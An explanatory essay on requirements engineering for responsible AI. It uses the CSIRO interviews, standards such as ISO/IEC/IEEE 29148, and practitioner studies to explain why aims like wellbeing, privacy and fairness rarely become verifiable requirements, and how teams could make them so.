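# Why ethical aims in AI projects are often not verifiable requirements, and how they can be made so

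## What the interviews found and what makes a requirement verifiable

*Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports that governments, companies and other organisations had issued nearly 100 sets of ethics principles for artificial intelligence by 2021. Privacy, security, fairness and the promotion of human values recur across them. Engineers cannot build directly from a principle, so they work from requirements, which are conditions that a system, or the process of building it, must meet. A requirement is verifiable if someone can check at a reasonable cost whether the system meets it. Many ethical aims in AI projects never become verifiable requirements, and wellbeing seems to become one less often than privacy or security.

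*Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports that projects often expressed principles such as wellbeing "only as indirect objectives". As an example, it quotes an interviewee at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, who said a project leader might frame a project as "working on improving [grass species] yield forecasting using machine learning". The interviewee added, "You do feel good about working on projects that provide environmental benefit."

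Someone can test the forecast by comparing the predicted yield with the grass that grew, but they can't test the environmental benefit because the interviewee did not say what it was. It might have been less fertiliser, less overgrazing, or something else. Until the team picks one, no result in the field could show that the project missed its environmental aim.

### The basic terms

"AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment" is a principle, which is a general statement of value. It comes from a voluntary list that the Australian government published. As the interviewee described it, the grass project turned this principle into an indirect objective, meaning that the ethical aim was part of the project's general purpose but set no condition for the system to meet.

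The international standard for writing requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a "statement which translates or expresses a need and its associated constraints and conditions". The need belongs to people, and engineers derive the requirement from it. In its *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023), INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, recommends distinguishing the two by using "the stakeholders need the system to" for a need and "the system shall" for a requirement.

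Rewording an aim as a "shall" statement does not make it verifiable. INCOSE gives the example of a need to comply with a safety regulation, which many teams restate as "the system shall comply with" that regulation. INCOSE calls this bad practice because the teams have not worked out what the system must do to comply. "The system shall benefit the environment" also leaves out what the system must do.

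Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that it does what its users and other affected people need. INCOSE expresses the difference as two questions, "Did we build it right?" and "Did we build the right thing?" A grass forecaster could pass verification by keeping its errors below an agreed limit and still fail validation if no farmer acted differently because of it.

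In the 29148 standard, "requirements verification" means checking that the written requirements are "well-formed". INCOSE reports that people commonly misread the phrase as a check on the finished product, which it calls "system verification". A well-formed requirement can still contain an incorrect value or misstate the need behind it, and a reviewer cannot detect either error from the wording alone.

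The last pair of terms is output and outcome. An output is what the system produces, such as a forecast, and an outcome is what happens in the world as a result. Lu and colleagues associate outputs with measures such as accuracy, and outcomes with whether the system provided the intended benefits. Even a perfect output may not lead to the intended outcome. Another CSIRO interviewee, whose work supported decisions about threatened species and ecosystems, hoped to help people decide well "when it matters the most", but that depended on the client following the system's recommendations. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021), the longest account of the interviews, reports that the same interviewee had seen a client agree on the criteria for a system's recommendations and then decide by other criteria.

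### What the standards ask for

Under the 1993 edition of the older standard, IEEE 830, a requirement is verifiable if a finite, cost-effective process can show that the system meets it. This wording is a paraphrase from *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods* (Bail, 2008). "Finite" means that the checking ends. "Cost-effective" rules out checks that are possible in principle but that no project would pay for.

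The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer quotes the 1998 edition's examples in *The charming naïveté of an IEEE standard* (2011). According to the standard, nobody can verify "works well", "good human interface" or "shall usually happen", because nobody can define "well", "good" or "usually". Its verifiable example is that a program shall produce its output within 20 seconds of an event 60% of the time, and within 30 seconds 100% of the time.

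IEEE (2011) replaced its older standard with the first edition of 29148. ISO/IEC/IEEE confirmed the current edition, from 2018, in a review completed in April 2025, and a third edition is now a committee draft.

The 2018 edition lists nine characteristics of a good individual requirement: necessary, appropriate, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible, verifiable, correct and conforming to the project's template. *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases "verifiable" as meaning that someone can confirm the requirement by an accepted method (inspection, analysis, demonstration or test). *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (2024) paraphrases it as meaning that fulfilment can be proven or, in the best case, measured. *UOOR* (2025), a paper on requirements methods, finds that the standard gives little guidance on how to achieve this beyond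 the remark that "verifiability is enhanced when the requirement is measurable".

According to that remark, measurement helps with verification but isn't required for it. This is useful for ethical aims, some of which have no obvious number attached. A process requirement is a requirement on how the work is done, such as holding a review with named participants before release. An inspector can verify from the minutes that the review took place, though this doesn't establish whether it did any good.

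*The Anatomy of Requirements*, a 2019 paper, uses two example sentences to show what makes a requirement verifiable. "The query shall be processed in real time" is not good enough, while "query response time shall be one millisecond or less" is better. Two people watching the same system could disagree about whether it works in real time, but they could settle whether it meets the one-millisecond limit by measuring it. The paper treats a requirement as a statement about a project, a system or its environment that the facts either confirm or refute. On that view, an outcome such as cleaner water can be the subject of a requirement, because it is a property of the environment.

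INCOSE says a requirement that describes an action should state what the system does, how well, and under what conditions. In one of the examples it takes from 29148, a radar shall detect targets out to 100 nautical miles at sea state 1 (sea state measures how rough the water is). The sea state is the condition and the range is the constraint. Even this model requirement leaves the tester to decide what share of targets the radar may miss.

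### Where the criteria are weaker than they look

The IEEE's own verifiable example is hard to check. Meyer points out that no tester can try every possible event, and that the 60% clause is a statement about probability, which means little without specific probabilistic assumptions. Suppose a tester samples 100 independent events and finds that 63 meet the 20-second limit. A system whose true rate is only 58% would do at least that well nearly one time in five. The 100% clause is even harder to verify, because 300 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Requirements on machine-learning models often specify a success rate, because a model is not right every time, so a threshold needs a sample size and a description of the cases to sample.

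*The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) similarly objects that tests can show only that a requirement is satisfied in specific instances, not in general. It also argues that the IEEE criterion is too generous because its wording could allow a vague requirement to count as verifiable.

Meyer's main objection is to the 1998 text's classing "the program shall never enter an infinite loop" as nonverifiable because testing it is theoretically impossible. He replies that although no general procedure can decide the matter for every program, an engineer can often prove it for a particular one. So a requirement that can't be tested may still be verifiable by analysis, which is one of the four methods that 29148 accepts. Testability is narrower than verifiability. Another ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, quoted in *Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells*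 (2024), defines it as the "extent to which an objective and feasible test can be designed".

Whether a requirement is verifiable also depends on who has to accept the evidence. INCOSE's current definition calls a requirement verifiable if engineers can verify its realisation "to the approving authority's satisfaction". Its 2015 wording, which Carson and Noel (2018) reproduce in *Formalizing Requirements Verification and Validation*, referred to the customer's satisfaction. The distinction hardly matters for a radar, but it may matter a good deal for an ethical aim, because the people whose privacy or health is at stake are often neither the customer nor the approving authority. For example, a buyer of grass forecasts could be satisfied without anyone having looked at the land.

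Carson and Noel recommend checking verifiability first. They argue that a reviewer cannot reliably judge whether a requirement is necessary, sufficient or feasible if it is unclear or incomplete. This seems right for ethical aims too, because a team cannot sensibly debate whether an environmental benefit is achievable or worth pursuing before it has said what the benefit is.

Other kinds of requirements also fall short of these criteria. Inthongsuk and colleagues cite a survey of 90 requirements engineers in which about 47% were unfamiliar with 29148. Their own study included ten industry practitioners, mostly from small and medium-sized firms in Thailand, and none used a formal checklist, standard or tool to review requirements. Some apparent failures of AI ethics are therefore probably due to general weaknesses in how software teams write requirements.

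### The CSIRO interviews

The researchers interviewed 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. They recruited people through a call for participation across the agency, then through recommendations from participants, and stopped when further interviews seemed to add no new perspectives. Ten participants worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five in land and water. More than half led a team or group. The median interview lasted 37 minutes.

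Participants received a summary of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles before their interviews. The interviewers first asked which three or four were most relevant to the participant's work. They then asked how each chosen principle had come up in that work, how the participant had addressed it, and what tools or processes would help. The researchers sorted the responses under the same eight principles. The counts below are the number of interviews in which a theme related to each principle came up.

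| Principle | What it asks of AI systems, in brief | Interviews (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | Operate reliably for their intended purpose | 19 |
| Transparency and explainability | Let people know when AI affects them, and what it is doing and why | 18 |
| Privacy protection and security | Respect privacy rights and keep data secure | 17 |
| Accountability | Have identifiable people answerable for outcomes, with human oversight | 13 |
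| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | Benefit individuals, society and the environment | 11 |
| Fairness | Be inclusive and avoid unfair discrimination | 10 |
| Contestability | Give people a timely way to challenge use or output | 8 |
| Human-centred values | Respect human rights, diversity and autonomy | 3 |

These numbers show only that a subject came up, not that a project had a requirement about it. They add up to 99, or almost five principles per interview, so the conversations went beyond the three or four that participants chose at the start. Privacy and security share a row because the government's list combines them, so they have no separate counts.

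The table and the text also appear to conflict. Sanderson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that privacy and security were "the most discussed requirements", yet in the table, reliability and transparency came up in more interviews. Lu and colleagues wrote more cautiously that privacy and security was among the most discussed. Participants may have talked about reliability and transparency as qualities they wanted, and about privacy as something they had to satisfy, but this explanation does not appear in the papers.

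The remarks fit that reading fairly well. One participant described going through a large amount of data to make sure it contained "not a single frame with a person in it". That is a pass-or-fail condition, even if checking it by hand was laborious. Another recalled a lengthy privacy impact assessment, after which the team built in privacy controls.

Participants mostly discussed wellbeing as a motive, for example for working with environmental data or controlling invasive species that carry human disease. One said it is "not an easy thing to see" how new technology "really affects society". Human-centred values came up in only three interviews, mostly in connection with projects that CSIRO had created with Indigenous groups. One participant said that "values are often implicit".

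There was at least one exception. A participant said environmental wellbeing was a big concern for a client, partly because some of the client's own customers had requirements about it. Environmental wellbeing can evidently become a requirement when a customer with a contract asks for it.

### Two versions of the central finding

The research team published two versions of its main conclusion that differ in scope. Lu and colleagues (2021) wrote that responsible AI requirements in general were "either omitted or mostly stated as high-level objectives", without a verifiable statement of the expected outputs or outcomes. Sanderson and colleagues (2022) said only that "some principles", with wellbeing as the example, were often just indirect objectives.

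Both statements rest on the same 21 interviews, so the 2022 paper does not independently confirm the 2021 one. Both also illustrate the point with the same remark about grass yields. Lu and colleagues quote more of it, including the comment that people get "a clear project objective upfront". The objective was clear about forecasting, but its environmental part had no criterion.

The evidence better supports the narrower version. In the discussion leading up to their general finding, Lu and colleagues say only that *some* principles, such as wellbeing, were *sometimes* left out or stated as an objective. The reports also contain examples of privacy conditions that a team did check. Neither paper gives the number of projects that lacked verifiable requirements, so no count supports "often" or "mostly".

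The study has other limits. All the participants came from one research organisation, and they had volunteered or been recommended by a colleague, which probably favours people interested in the subject. Sanderson and colleagues concede that the participants' views may not represent the wider AI community. Lu and colleagues concede this too, but still believe that the study generalises to most AI development teams. That seems optimistic, because they also observe that most participants worked mainly on research projects and concentrated on building models. A research group may write few formal requirements of any kind. The methods sections describe only interviews, with no examination of project documents, so the finding is based on what people said about their projects.

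The interviews also took place more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the projects participants described were mostly specialised ones, such as yield forecasts, patient risk scores and drones. A team that builds on a general-purpose language model may not know in advance what people will use it for, which makes the relevant outcomes harder to list. The CSIRO interviews provide a careful description of the pattern and a plausible contrast between privacy and wellbeing, but later studies of practice elsewhere are a better guide to how common the pattern is now.

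Lu and colleagues offer a partial explanation of that contrast. Privacy and security, reliability and safety, and fairness can all count as quality requirements, which concern how well a system does something, and engineers have long-established methods for security and reliability in particular. Lu and colleagues would treat wellbeing and human-centred values as functional requirements, meaning things the system must do, but they found a lack of work on how to put either into practice. They recommend, among other practices, writing "verifiable ethical requirements", but note that this is hard for some intangible ethical requirements.

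## Why ethical aims are hard to state as tests

Some ethical aims are hard to turn into verifiable requirements, even for a team with time and goodwill. Organisations also give teams reasons to leave aims vague, but several obstacles come from the aims themselves. These seem to affect wellbeing more than privacy or security, though they affect all three.

### Goals that a system meets by degree

Security is never complete in the way that a payment to the right account is, because a bank can always add another safeguard. In the early 1990s the computer scientists John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon proposed a way to handle goals of this kind in software design. *The NFR Framework in Action*, a chapter of their later book with Eric Yu, calls such a goal a softgoal ("NFR" stands for non-functional requirement). Designers "satisfice" a softgoal by finding a solution that is good enough,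 even if it may not be the best. The chapter takes this idea from Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions.

The chapter's example is a credit card system. The designers start from "secure accounts" and split it into confidentiality, integrity and availability. To protect confidentiality, they decide that only authorised people may see account information, so the system has to identify users, authenticate them and check that they are eligible. It can authenticate them with a PIN, a signature comparison or additional identification. A tester can check whether the system refuses a wrong PIN, but can't check "secure accounts" in the same way, because the designers have to judge whether all these measures together provide enough security.

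Security is therefore a softgoal, like wellbeing, but the credit card designers take its breakdown from catalogues of known subgoals and techniques, which specialists have built up from textbooks and earlier projects. Lu and colleagues found little comparable work on wellbeing, so the grass-yield team would have had to work out most of the breakdown itself.

Testing a softgoal also requires a cut-off, which the goal itself does not determine. Maalej, Pham and Chazette (2023), in *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI*, observe that stakeholders often agree only that a model should be as accurate as possible. They think it can be difficult or even unreasonable to ask for exact values early in a project, and they suggest agreeing on broad levels instead. For instance, a model's precision (the share of its positive identifications that are correct) might have to reach 80% in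 the first release and 90% in the second. A tester can check whether a model meets these levels, but a model at 79.9% is hardly worse than one at 80%, so the stakeholders need some reason for setting the cut-off at 80%.

"As accurate as possible" is also hard to test because it requires a comparison. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, points out that an engineer can check a fixed condition by looking at one design, but can check whether a design is the best only by comparing it with others. If a project promises to be as beneficial as possible and nobody builds an alternative, no test of the finished system can show that the project fell short.

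*Superintelligence Safety* (2019) draws on earlier work by Jureta and colleagues, who treat a measurable constraint as a "justified approximation" of a softgoal. The constraints should preserve people's preferences, so that someone who cares more about one softgoal than another ranks the matching constraints in the same order. The paper predicts that engineers will usually have to derive these constraints themselves. A limit on response time needs little justification because users dislike waiting, but a wellbeing measure requires an argument about what makes people's lives go better.

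### Effects that lie outside the system

In *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated what a system does from what people want to happen because of it. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course definitions, summarises their main terms:

- A requirement (R) describes the environment as people would like it to be because of the system. "Environment" here means the part of the world that the project concerns.
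- A domain assumption (K) describes the environment as it is without the system, or in spite of it.
- A specification (S) describes behaviour that engineers can build directly.

Zave and Jackson require a proof that K and S together entail R:

K, S ⊢ R

They also require K and S to be consistent with each other. Jureta explains that the proof would otherwise be worthless, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

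*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) uses a lift to illustrate the relation between a specification and a requirement. The specification includes sending a control signal, while the requirement is that the lift arrives safely at the right floor. The signal achieves this only if the motor, cable and brakes behave as the engineers assume.

In the grass project, S would be that the system forecasts yield to within an agreed error. R would be the unnamed environmental benefit. Suppose, purely to trace the reasoning, that the team hoped for less fertiliser washing into streams. K would then have to include at least these assumptions:

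- **Farmers.** They receive the forecast before they decide how much fertiliser to spread. They trust it enough to change that decision. They use it to cut fertiliser that would be wasted, and not to add more wherever they expect extra grass in return.
- **Fertiliser.** Farmers currently spread more than the grass takes up, so there is a surplus to cut. What they save on one field does not end up on another.
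- **Land.** The slope, soil and rainfall are such that surplus fertiliser does reach the streams. Nutrients already in the soil do not keep leaking at the old rate for years. Farmers do not respond to lower costs by using the land more intensively in ways that pollute the streams again.

None of these eight assumptions concerns the accuracy of the forecast, so halving the forecasting error would leave all eight as doubtful as before. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be about 43%. The assumption about how farmers use the forecast looks especially weak, because a better yield forecast is just as useful to a farmer who wants more grass. A different benefit, such as less overgrazing, would need a different list of assumptions, so the team cannot write K until it has chosen R.

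Observing the streams would not show whether the forecasts had worked either. If the streams stayed polluted, the team would not know which assumption had failed. If they became cleaner, the cause might be a rise in fertiliser prices, in which case K alone would have been enough for R and the forecasts would have contributed nothing.

Maalej and colleagues describe a Google model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that performed very well in the laboratory. When Google deployed it in Thai hospitals, about 20% of the images fell short of the quality the developers had assumed, and accuracy dropped. The system also disrupted the nurses' work. The laboratory tests could not have revealed either problem, because both arose from conditions in the hospitals.

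Developers have limited influence over such assumptions. One CSIRO interviewee told Sanderson and colleagues that a team can attach cautions to a model, but the cautions "won't necessarily be respected in practice".

Some privacy requirements need few domain assumptions. The interviewee who had to make sure that no frame in a dataset showed a person was checking data the team already held, so the result barely depended on anyone else's behaviour. A broader privacy aim, such as making it impossible to identify anyone from published results, needs more assumptions because outsiders may be able to combine the results with other data.

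Zave and Jackson ask for a proof of R but only an informal check that K is true, so a valid proof can rest on guesses about farmers. The relation is therefore probably more useful for finding missing assumptions than for certifying that a benefit will follow. Its scope is also limited. A companion paper, *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), says that it covers what people often call functional requirements, and it is unclear whether wellbeing belongs among them. Lu and colleagues treated wellbeing as functional in 2021. A few months later, *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) placed benefit to individuals, society and the environment under "human values", which it classed as non-functional.

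### Concepts that people define differently

*A Never-Ending Story* (2025) retells a dispute that Zave and Jackson invented. An engineer writes a logical formula under which everyone enrolled in a course is a student. A colleague doubts that only students enrol in courses, and the engineer replies that "student" here means anyone enrolled in a course. The formula is precise, but the two still have different groups of people in mind. Formal notation would likewise not settle what "wellbeing" covers.

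In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach approach such disputes with methods from the social sciences. They use the term "construct" for something that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, such as income, and that inference depends on assumptions. For example, income is a poor guide to the status of a retired person with large savings. Jacobs and Wallach therefore ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning it gives similar results in similar cases, and valid, meaning it captures the construct. They describe fairness as an essentially contested construct because people hold competing views about what it is.

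Wallach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide the path from a concept to a result into four levels:

1. The background concept is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word.
2. The systematised concept is the explicit definition that the evaluators choose from that range.
3. The measurement instrument is the procedure that applies the definition, such as a questionnaire or a set of test prompts with scoring rules.
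4. The measurements are the results that the instrument produces.

Evaluators then use what they learn to question the earlier choices. Wallach and colleagues argue that people who evaluate AI systems often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The definition is then implicit in the instrument, where others can't easily examine it.

Wellbeing shows why the second level matters. *IEEE 7010* (2020), a paper on the IEEE's standard for assessing how AI affects wellbeing, reports that some scholars distinguish hedonic wellbeing (roughly, feeling good), eudaimonic wellbeing (roughly, living a meaningful or flourishing life) and social wellbeing. People taking a demanding course with an AI tutor might report more stress but also a stronger sense of purpose. The tutor would then appear to reduce wellbeing on a questionnaire about mood and increase it on one about purpose. Both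 questionnaires could be reliable, and a larger sample would not remove the disagreement. The paper itself uses a broader idea of wellbeing that includes human rights and environmental sustainability.

The CSIRO interviewees also disagreed about fairness. Sanderson and colleagues report that some participants understood it as training on diverse data and others as removing identifying information. One said that a loan system must treat every population the same way, but that medical research often has to exclude groups at first to find a signal. Another wanted the people who bear a system's costs to receive its benefits. Sanderson and colleagues add that an algorithm cannot satisfy multiple definitions of fairness at once, which is true of some well-known pairs but not in general. If two groups differ in how often they repay loans, for instance, an imperfect risk score cannot be equally well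 calibrated for both groups and also have equal error rates for both.

Privacy is also disputed. A participant who worked with Indigenous groups said that decisions about data depended on whose country and whose knowledge the data involved, and on whether a place was sacred. A test that checked only for names and addresses would miss these factors.

A team can write a verifiable requirement even when people disagree about a concept, as long as it picks a definition, tests against it, and presents the result as a result about that definition. Wallach and colleagues see a practical benefit in separating the definition from the test, because people without technical training can then take part in the debate about the definition. Somebody still has to decide whose definition to use, and testing can't settle that.

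### Behaviour that nobody can fully specify in advance

Engineers often train a model because they can't write the rule they need. No programmer could list every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian, so the team collects labelled examples and fits a model to them. As a result, the specification is incomplete. The team can say what the model is for and how often it should be right, but not what it will do with every image.

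Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply Zave and Jackson's relation to learned systems and call complete specification in advance "unrealistic". They searched for failures in a simulated automatic braking system by varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of travel. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, some with pedestrians crossing from left to right, and some with bad weather. A careful engineer might have thought to write a requirement about children, but would have had less obvious reason to write one about pedestrians crossing from left to right.

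After such a failure, Bennaceur and colleagues allow the team to change the system, refine the requirement, or state more precisely the conditions under which the requirement applies. They treat a failure in extreme fog as evidence that the team had not set those conditions properly. Restating the conditions is reasonable for a car that can refuse to drive in fog, but it is riskier for an ethical aim. A team whose system works badly for speakers of a minority language could meet the requirement by declaring them outside its intended users, without improving the system for anyone.

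Evidence about a learned system is also statistical. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that a single wrong answer does not show that such a system is defective. What matters is the error rate, and that depends on the mix of cases. In his example, a developer guarantees that a model will classify 90% of images correctly. The model gets 95% of cats right but only 85% of dogs. Two testers each use 1,000 images:

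| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Approximate ratio in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The same model passes with the first tester and fails with the second, although neither tester made an arithmetical mistake. Wiesbrock's answer is to include each kind of case in the test as often as it occurs where people will use the system. That suits a guarantee about average accuracy, but it can hide poor treatment of a small group. If a system is right for only 50% of a group that makes up 2% of the population and for 92% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still above 91%.

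Some systems also keep changing after a test. Speaking of such systems, one interviewee asked Lu and colleagues, "When do you have a complete assessment really?" If a model continues to learn, the version that passed the test may no longer be in use.

An AI system can have verifiable requirements even if its specification is incomplete. The 2022 roadmap by Lu and colleagues says that AI systems "cannot be fully specified", but advises engineers to make ethical requirements measurable where they sensibly can. For example, a team can set a maximum error rate without knowing which cases the model will get wrong.

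Learned behaviour complicates privacy and security as well as wellbeing, so it can't by itself explain why wellbeing is harder to state as a test. It does make slow outcomes harder to test, because learned behaviour calls for statistical evidence, which needs many trials. A tester can run many simulated road crossings in a day, while a farm usually provides one growing season a year.

### Principles that conflict

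Two requirements can each be verifiable and still be impossible to meet together. Under Zave and Jackson's conditions, the domain knowledge K and the specification S must be consistent and must together entail every requirement in R, so the requirements must also be consistent with one another. If they conflict, no design can satisfy them all, and someone has to relax one.

The CSIRO interviewees gave many examples of tension between principles. Aggregating data protects individuals but can make a model less accurate. Finding out who was responsible for a failure may require sensitive information that the parties do not want to share. One medical researcher restricted data to a single ethnic group to make a reliable result easier to obtain, though this made the work somewhat less fair. Another participant's team had sometimes chosen a model it could explain over one that performed slightly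 better.

Lu and colleagues found that developers usually dealt with such conflicts by following one principle and overriding the other. They contrast this with a balanced trade-off in which stakeholders make the final decision about value and risk. Sanderson and colleagues say only that one principle was chosen over others "in many trade-off cases", and neither paper gives a count. The practice would help to explain why some aims never become requirements. If a developer settles a conflict privately and records only the chosen principle, a tester has nothing to check for the other one.

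In the credit card example from *The NFR Framework in Action*, checking every user's eligibility protects confidentiality but slows the system down. The developer accepts the slowdown and records the reason, which is that an optimised check will not slow responses much. That claim might be wrong, but someone can later test it by measuring the response time.

Some conflicts come from a particular design and disappear with a different one. An interviewee who worked with genomic data suggested federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model without handing over their data. This can ease the conflict between privacy and the need for large datasets. Other conflicts, including the one between the two definitions of fair lending, remain under any design.

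The interviewees hardly mentioned wellbeing, and the conflicts they described mostly involved privacy, reliability, fairness, accountability and explainability. The aim was probably too vague for anyone to notice a conflict, though it's possible that wellbeing rarely conflicts with anything. Maalej and colleagues point out that training and retraining models can use a lot of energy, so pursuing accuracy can make a project less environmentally sustainable. The grass-yield team would have run into that conflict only if someone had set a limit on the project's energy use.

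### Privacy, security and wellbeing compared

These obstacles affect the three aims to different degrees. The 2022 roadmap describes security as a well-studied quality attribute. Privacy is not a standard quality attribute of software, according to the same paper, but engineers increasingly treat it as a requirement because of laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Wellbeing is less well studied than security and has less legal backing than privacy. The comparison below is a rough judgement about typical projects, and a narrow wellbeing aim could well be easier to test than a broad privacy one.

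| | Privacy | Security | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition | Partial: the law supplies common terms, but people differ over what is private | Fairly good: engineers commonly divide it into confidentiality, integrity and availability | Weak: scholars distinguish several kinds, and environmental benefit adds more |
| Visibility in outputs | High if an output contains personal data, low if outsiders can only infer it | Low in normal use, higher when a tester attacks the system | Usually low, because the benefit depends on what people do with the output |
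| Legal backing | Strong where laws such as the GDPR apply | Strong for personal data, varied elsewhere | Patchy: laws cover parts of it, such as pollution, but the Australian AI principle is voluntary |
| Time before effects appear | Exposure can be immediate, though harm may come much later | Immediate in a test attack, unpredictable in a real one | Often months or years |

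## Why project teams leave the aims unspecified

Even when a team can write a testable condition for an ethical aim, someone has to decide that the work is worth doing. Defining wellbeing takes time, testing for it takes data, and a manager has to accept a delay if the test fails. Researchers have offered many explanations for why companies don't prioritize this work. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, gave five, including a divide between disciplines and an overabundance of tools. *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (2024), a literature review, also gave five, including abstract guidelines, success measures that are hard to put into practice, and a lack of advocates inside the company.

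Such lists do not show which causes matter most. Most of the evidence from interviews and surveys of practitioners concerns three of them: low priority, missing expertise, and a lack of customer demand or legal requirements.

### How widespread the complaints are

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI in companies. "Responsible AI" is its umbrella term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar aims. More than 120 studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 find that practitioners lack the expertise or training for it, and more than 100 find that the available guidelines, policies and tools are too abstract to apply.

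At least 81 of the 161 studies must therefore report both low priority and missing expertise, so the counts cannot separate the two causes. The counts are also of papers, not companies or projects. About two-thirds of the studies used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review is good evidence that practitioners widely blame low priority and missing expertise, but it doesn't show how much a team's requirements would improve if its company fixed either one. It also covers responsible AI work in general, and writing requirements is only part of that work.

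Some companies now specify some of these aims. In earlier studies, a few committed individuals typically did this work on their own initiative, but studies since about 2023 describe dedicated jobs, formal company policies and routine fairness testing. In one study from the review, German practitioners had formal requirements for explainability, which came from regulators, clients, risk managers and internal ethics policies. Another researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

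However, a written requirement does not guarantee a competent test. Deng and colleagues found that organisations in finance, human resources and healthcare often made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal commitment, but rarely assigned people with the skills to do it. They warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts procedures that satisfy a regulator without changing its products much.

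### Low priority and missing expertise

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. Their recruitment messages did not mention fairness, which made it less likely that only enthusiasts would volunteer. Ten participants reported no official documentation of fairness requirements. When weighing trade-offs with performance, usability and deadlines, 16 did not consider fairness, six treated it as negotiable and four treated it as a core value. One of the four would extend a deadline to get fairness right, while one of the six would deliver on time and tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained.

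Deadlines look less important in another part of the same interviews. When discussing challenges in identifying and applying fairness, 12 participants named problems with data and only one named a lack of time. Practitioners may take deadlines so much for granted that they don't mention them, or the questions about trade-offs may have made deadlines seem more decisive than they were.

A project may lack a fairness requirement because fairness has low priority, and the missing requirement may in turn keep the priority low. One participant said that "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized". Another had not faced a trade-off involving fairness because the project had no fairness requirement. A team in that position probably needs a client, regulator or senior manager to intervene.

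Some of the omissions may have been reasonable. Some participants worked on wireless communication, optical detection or remote sensing, where a fairness requirement might have had little relevance. The counts do not separate these projects from those in finance or healthcare.

A lack of expertise was also clear in these interviews. One participant said that a Covid-19 model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. Eleven of the 26 participants used ordinary performance measures in place of fairness metrics, 12 did little or no fairness evaluation, and only three used explicit fairness metrics. (Some fell into more than one group.) Someone who believes an accurate model is fair has no reason to write a separate fairness requirement. A lack of expertise can also lead to bad specifications. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without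 understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify the model.

Baldassarre, Gigante and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in practice*, come closest to testing the two explanations against each other. They surveyed 23 practitioners and interviewed 11 more about transparency, fairness, security and privacy. Half of the 34 said that their team had found a problem with one of these and had not fixed it. Twelve responses to a follow-up question about the reasons were as follows:

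| Reason for not fixing the problem | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix would take too much time | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| The fix would probably reduce the system's performance | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| The fix needed more human effort than the team could afford | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| No tool automated the fix | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The fix cost too much money | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Nobody had an idea how to fix it | 0 | 9 | 3 |

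These teams seem to have lacked time and resources more than ideas. But the researchers had deliberately recruited people with at least basic knowledge of the principles or experience in addressing them, so a complete lack of ideas was unlikely. The question also concerned problems the team had already found, and expertise probably matters more for noticing a problem.

Baldassarre and colleagues also asked participants when in a project they dealt with the principles. Most did so during design and development, and very few while defining the requirements. This timing would make the shortage of time worse, because a team that first considers fairness after agreeing the requirements and schedule has to take time for it from work it has already promised.

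### Customers, the law and divided responsibility

*Implementing AI Ethics* (Agbese, Khan and Mohanani, 2023) reports interviews with ten executives and consultants from ten Finnish software companies. The interviewees saw no financial value in ethical requirements because customers were not asking for them. One said that customers who do not demand strong ethical consideration will not pay for it, and that the company was therefore not ready to build it.

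Privacy was the exception, because the law required it. Several interviewees said that checking for GDPR compliance was part of their everyday work, and the researchers found no other ethical requirement that the companies put into practice this way.

Wellbeing had no comparable place. Agbese and colleagues suggest that companies could handle it through "sustainability requirements" and market the result much as energy companies market green power. They are largely proposing what would be practicable, not describing what the companies did. One executive did draw the parallel with environmental values, saying companies think about them because customers demand it and, to a lesser extent, because of legislation and taxes.

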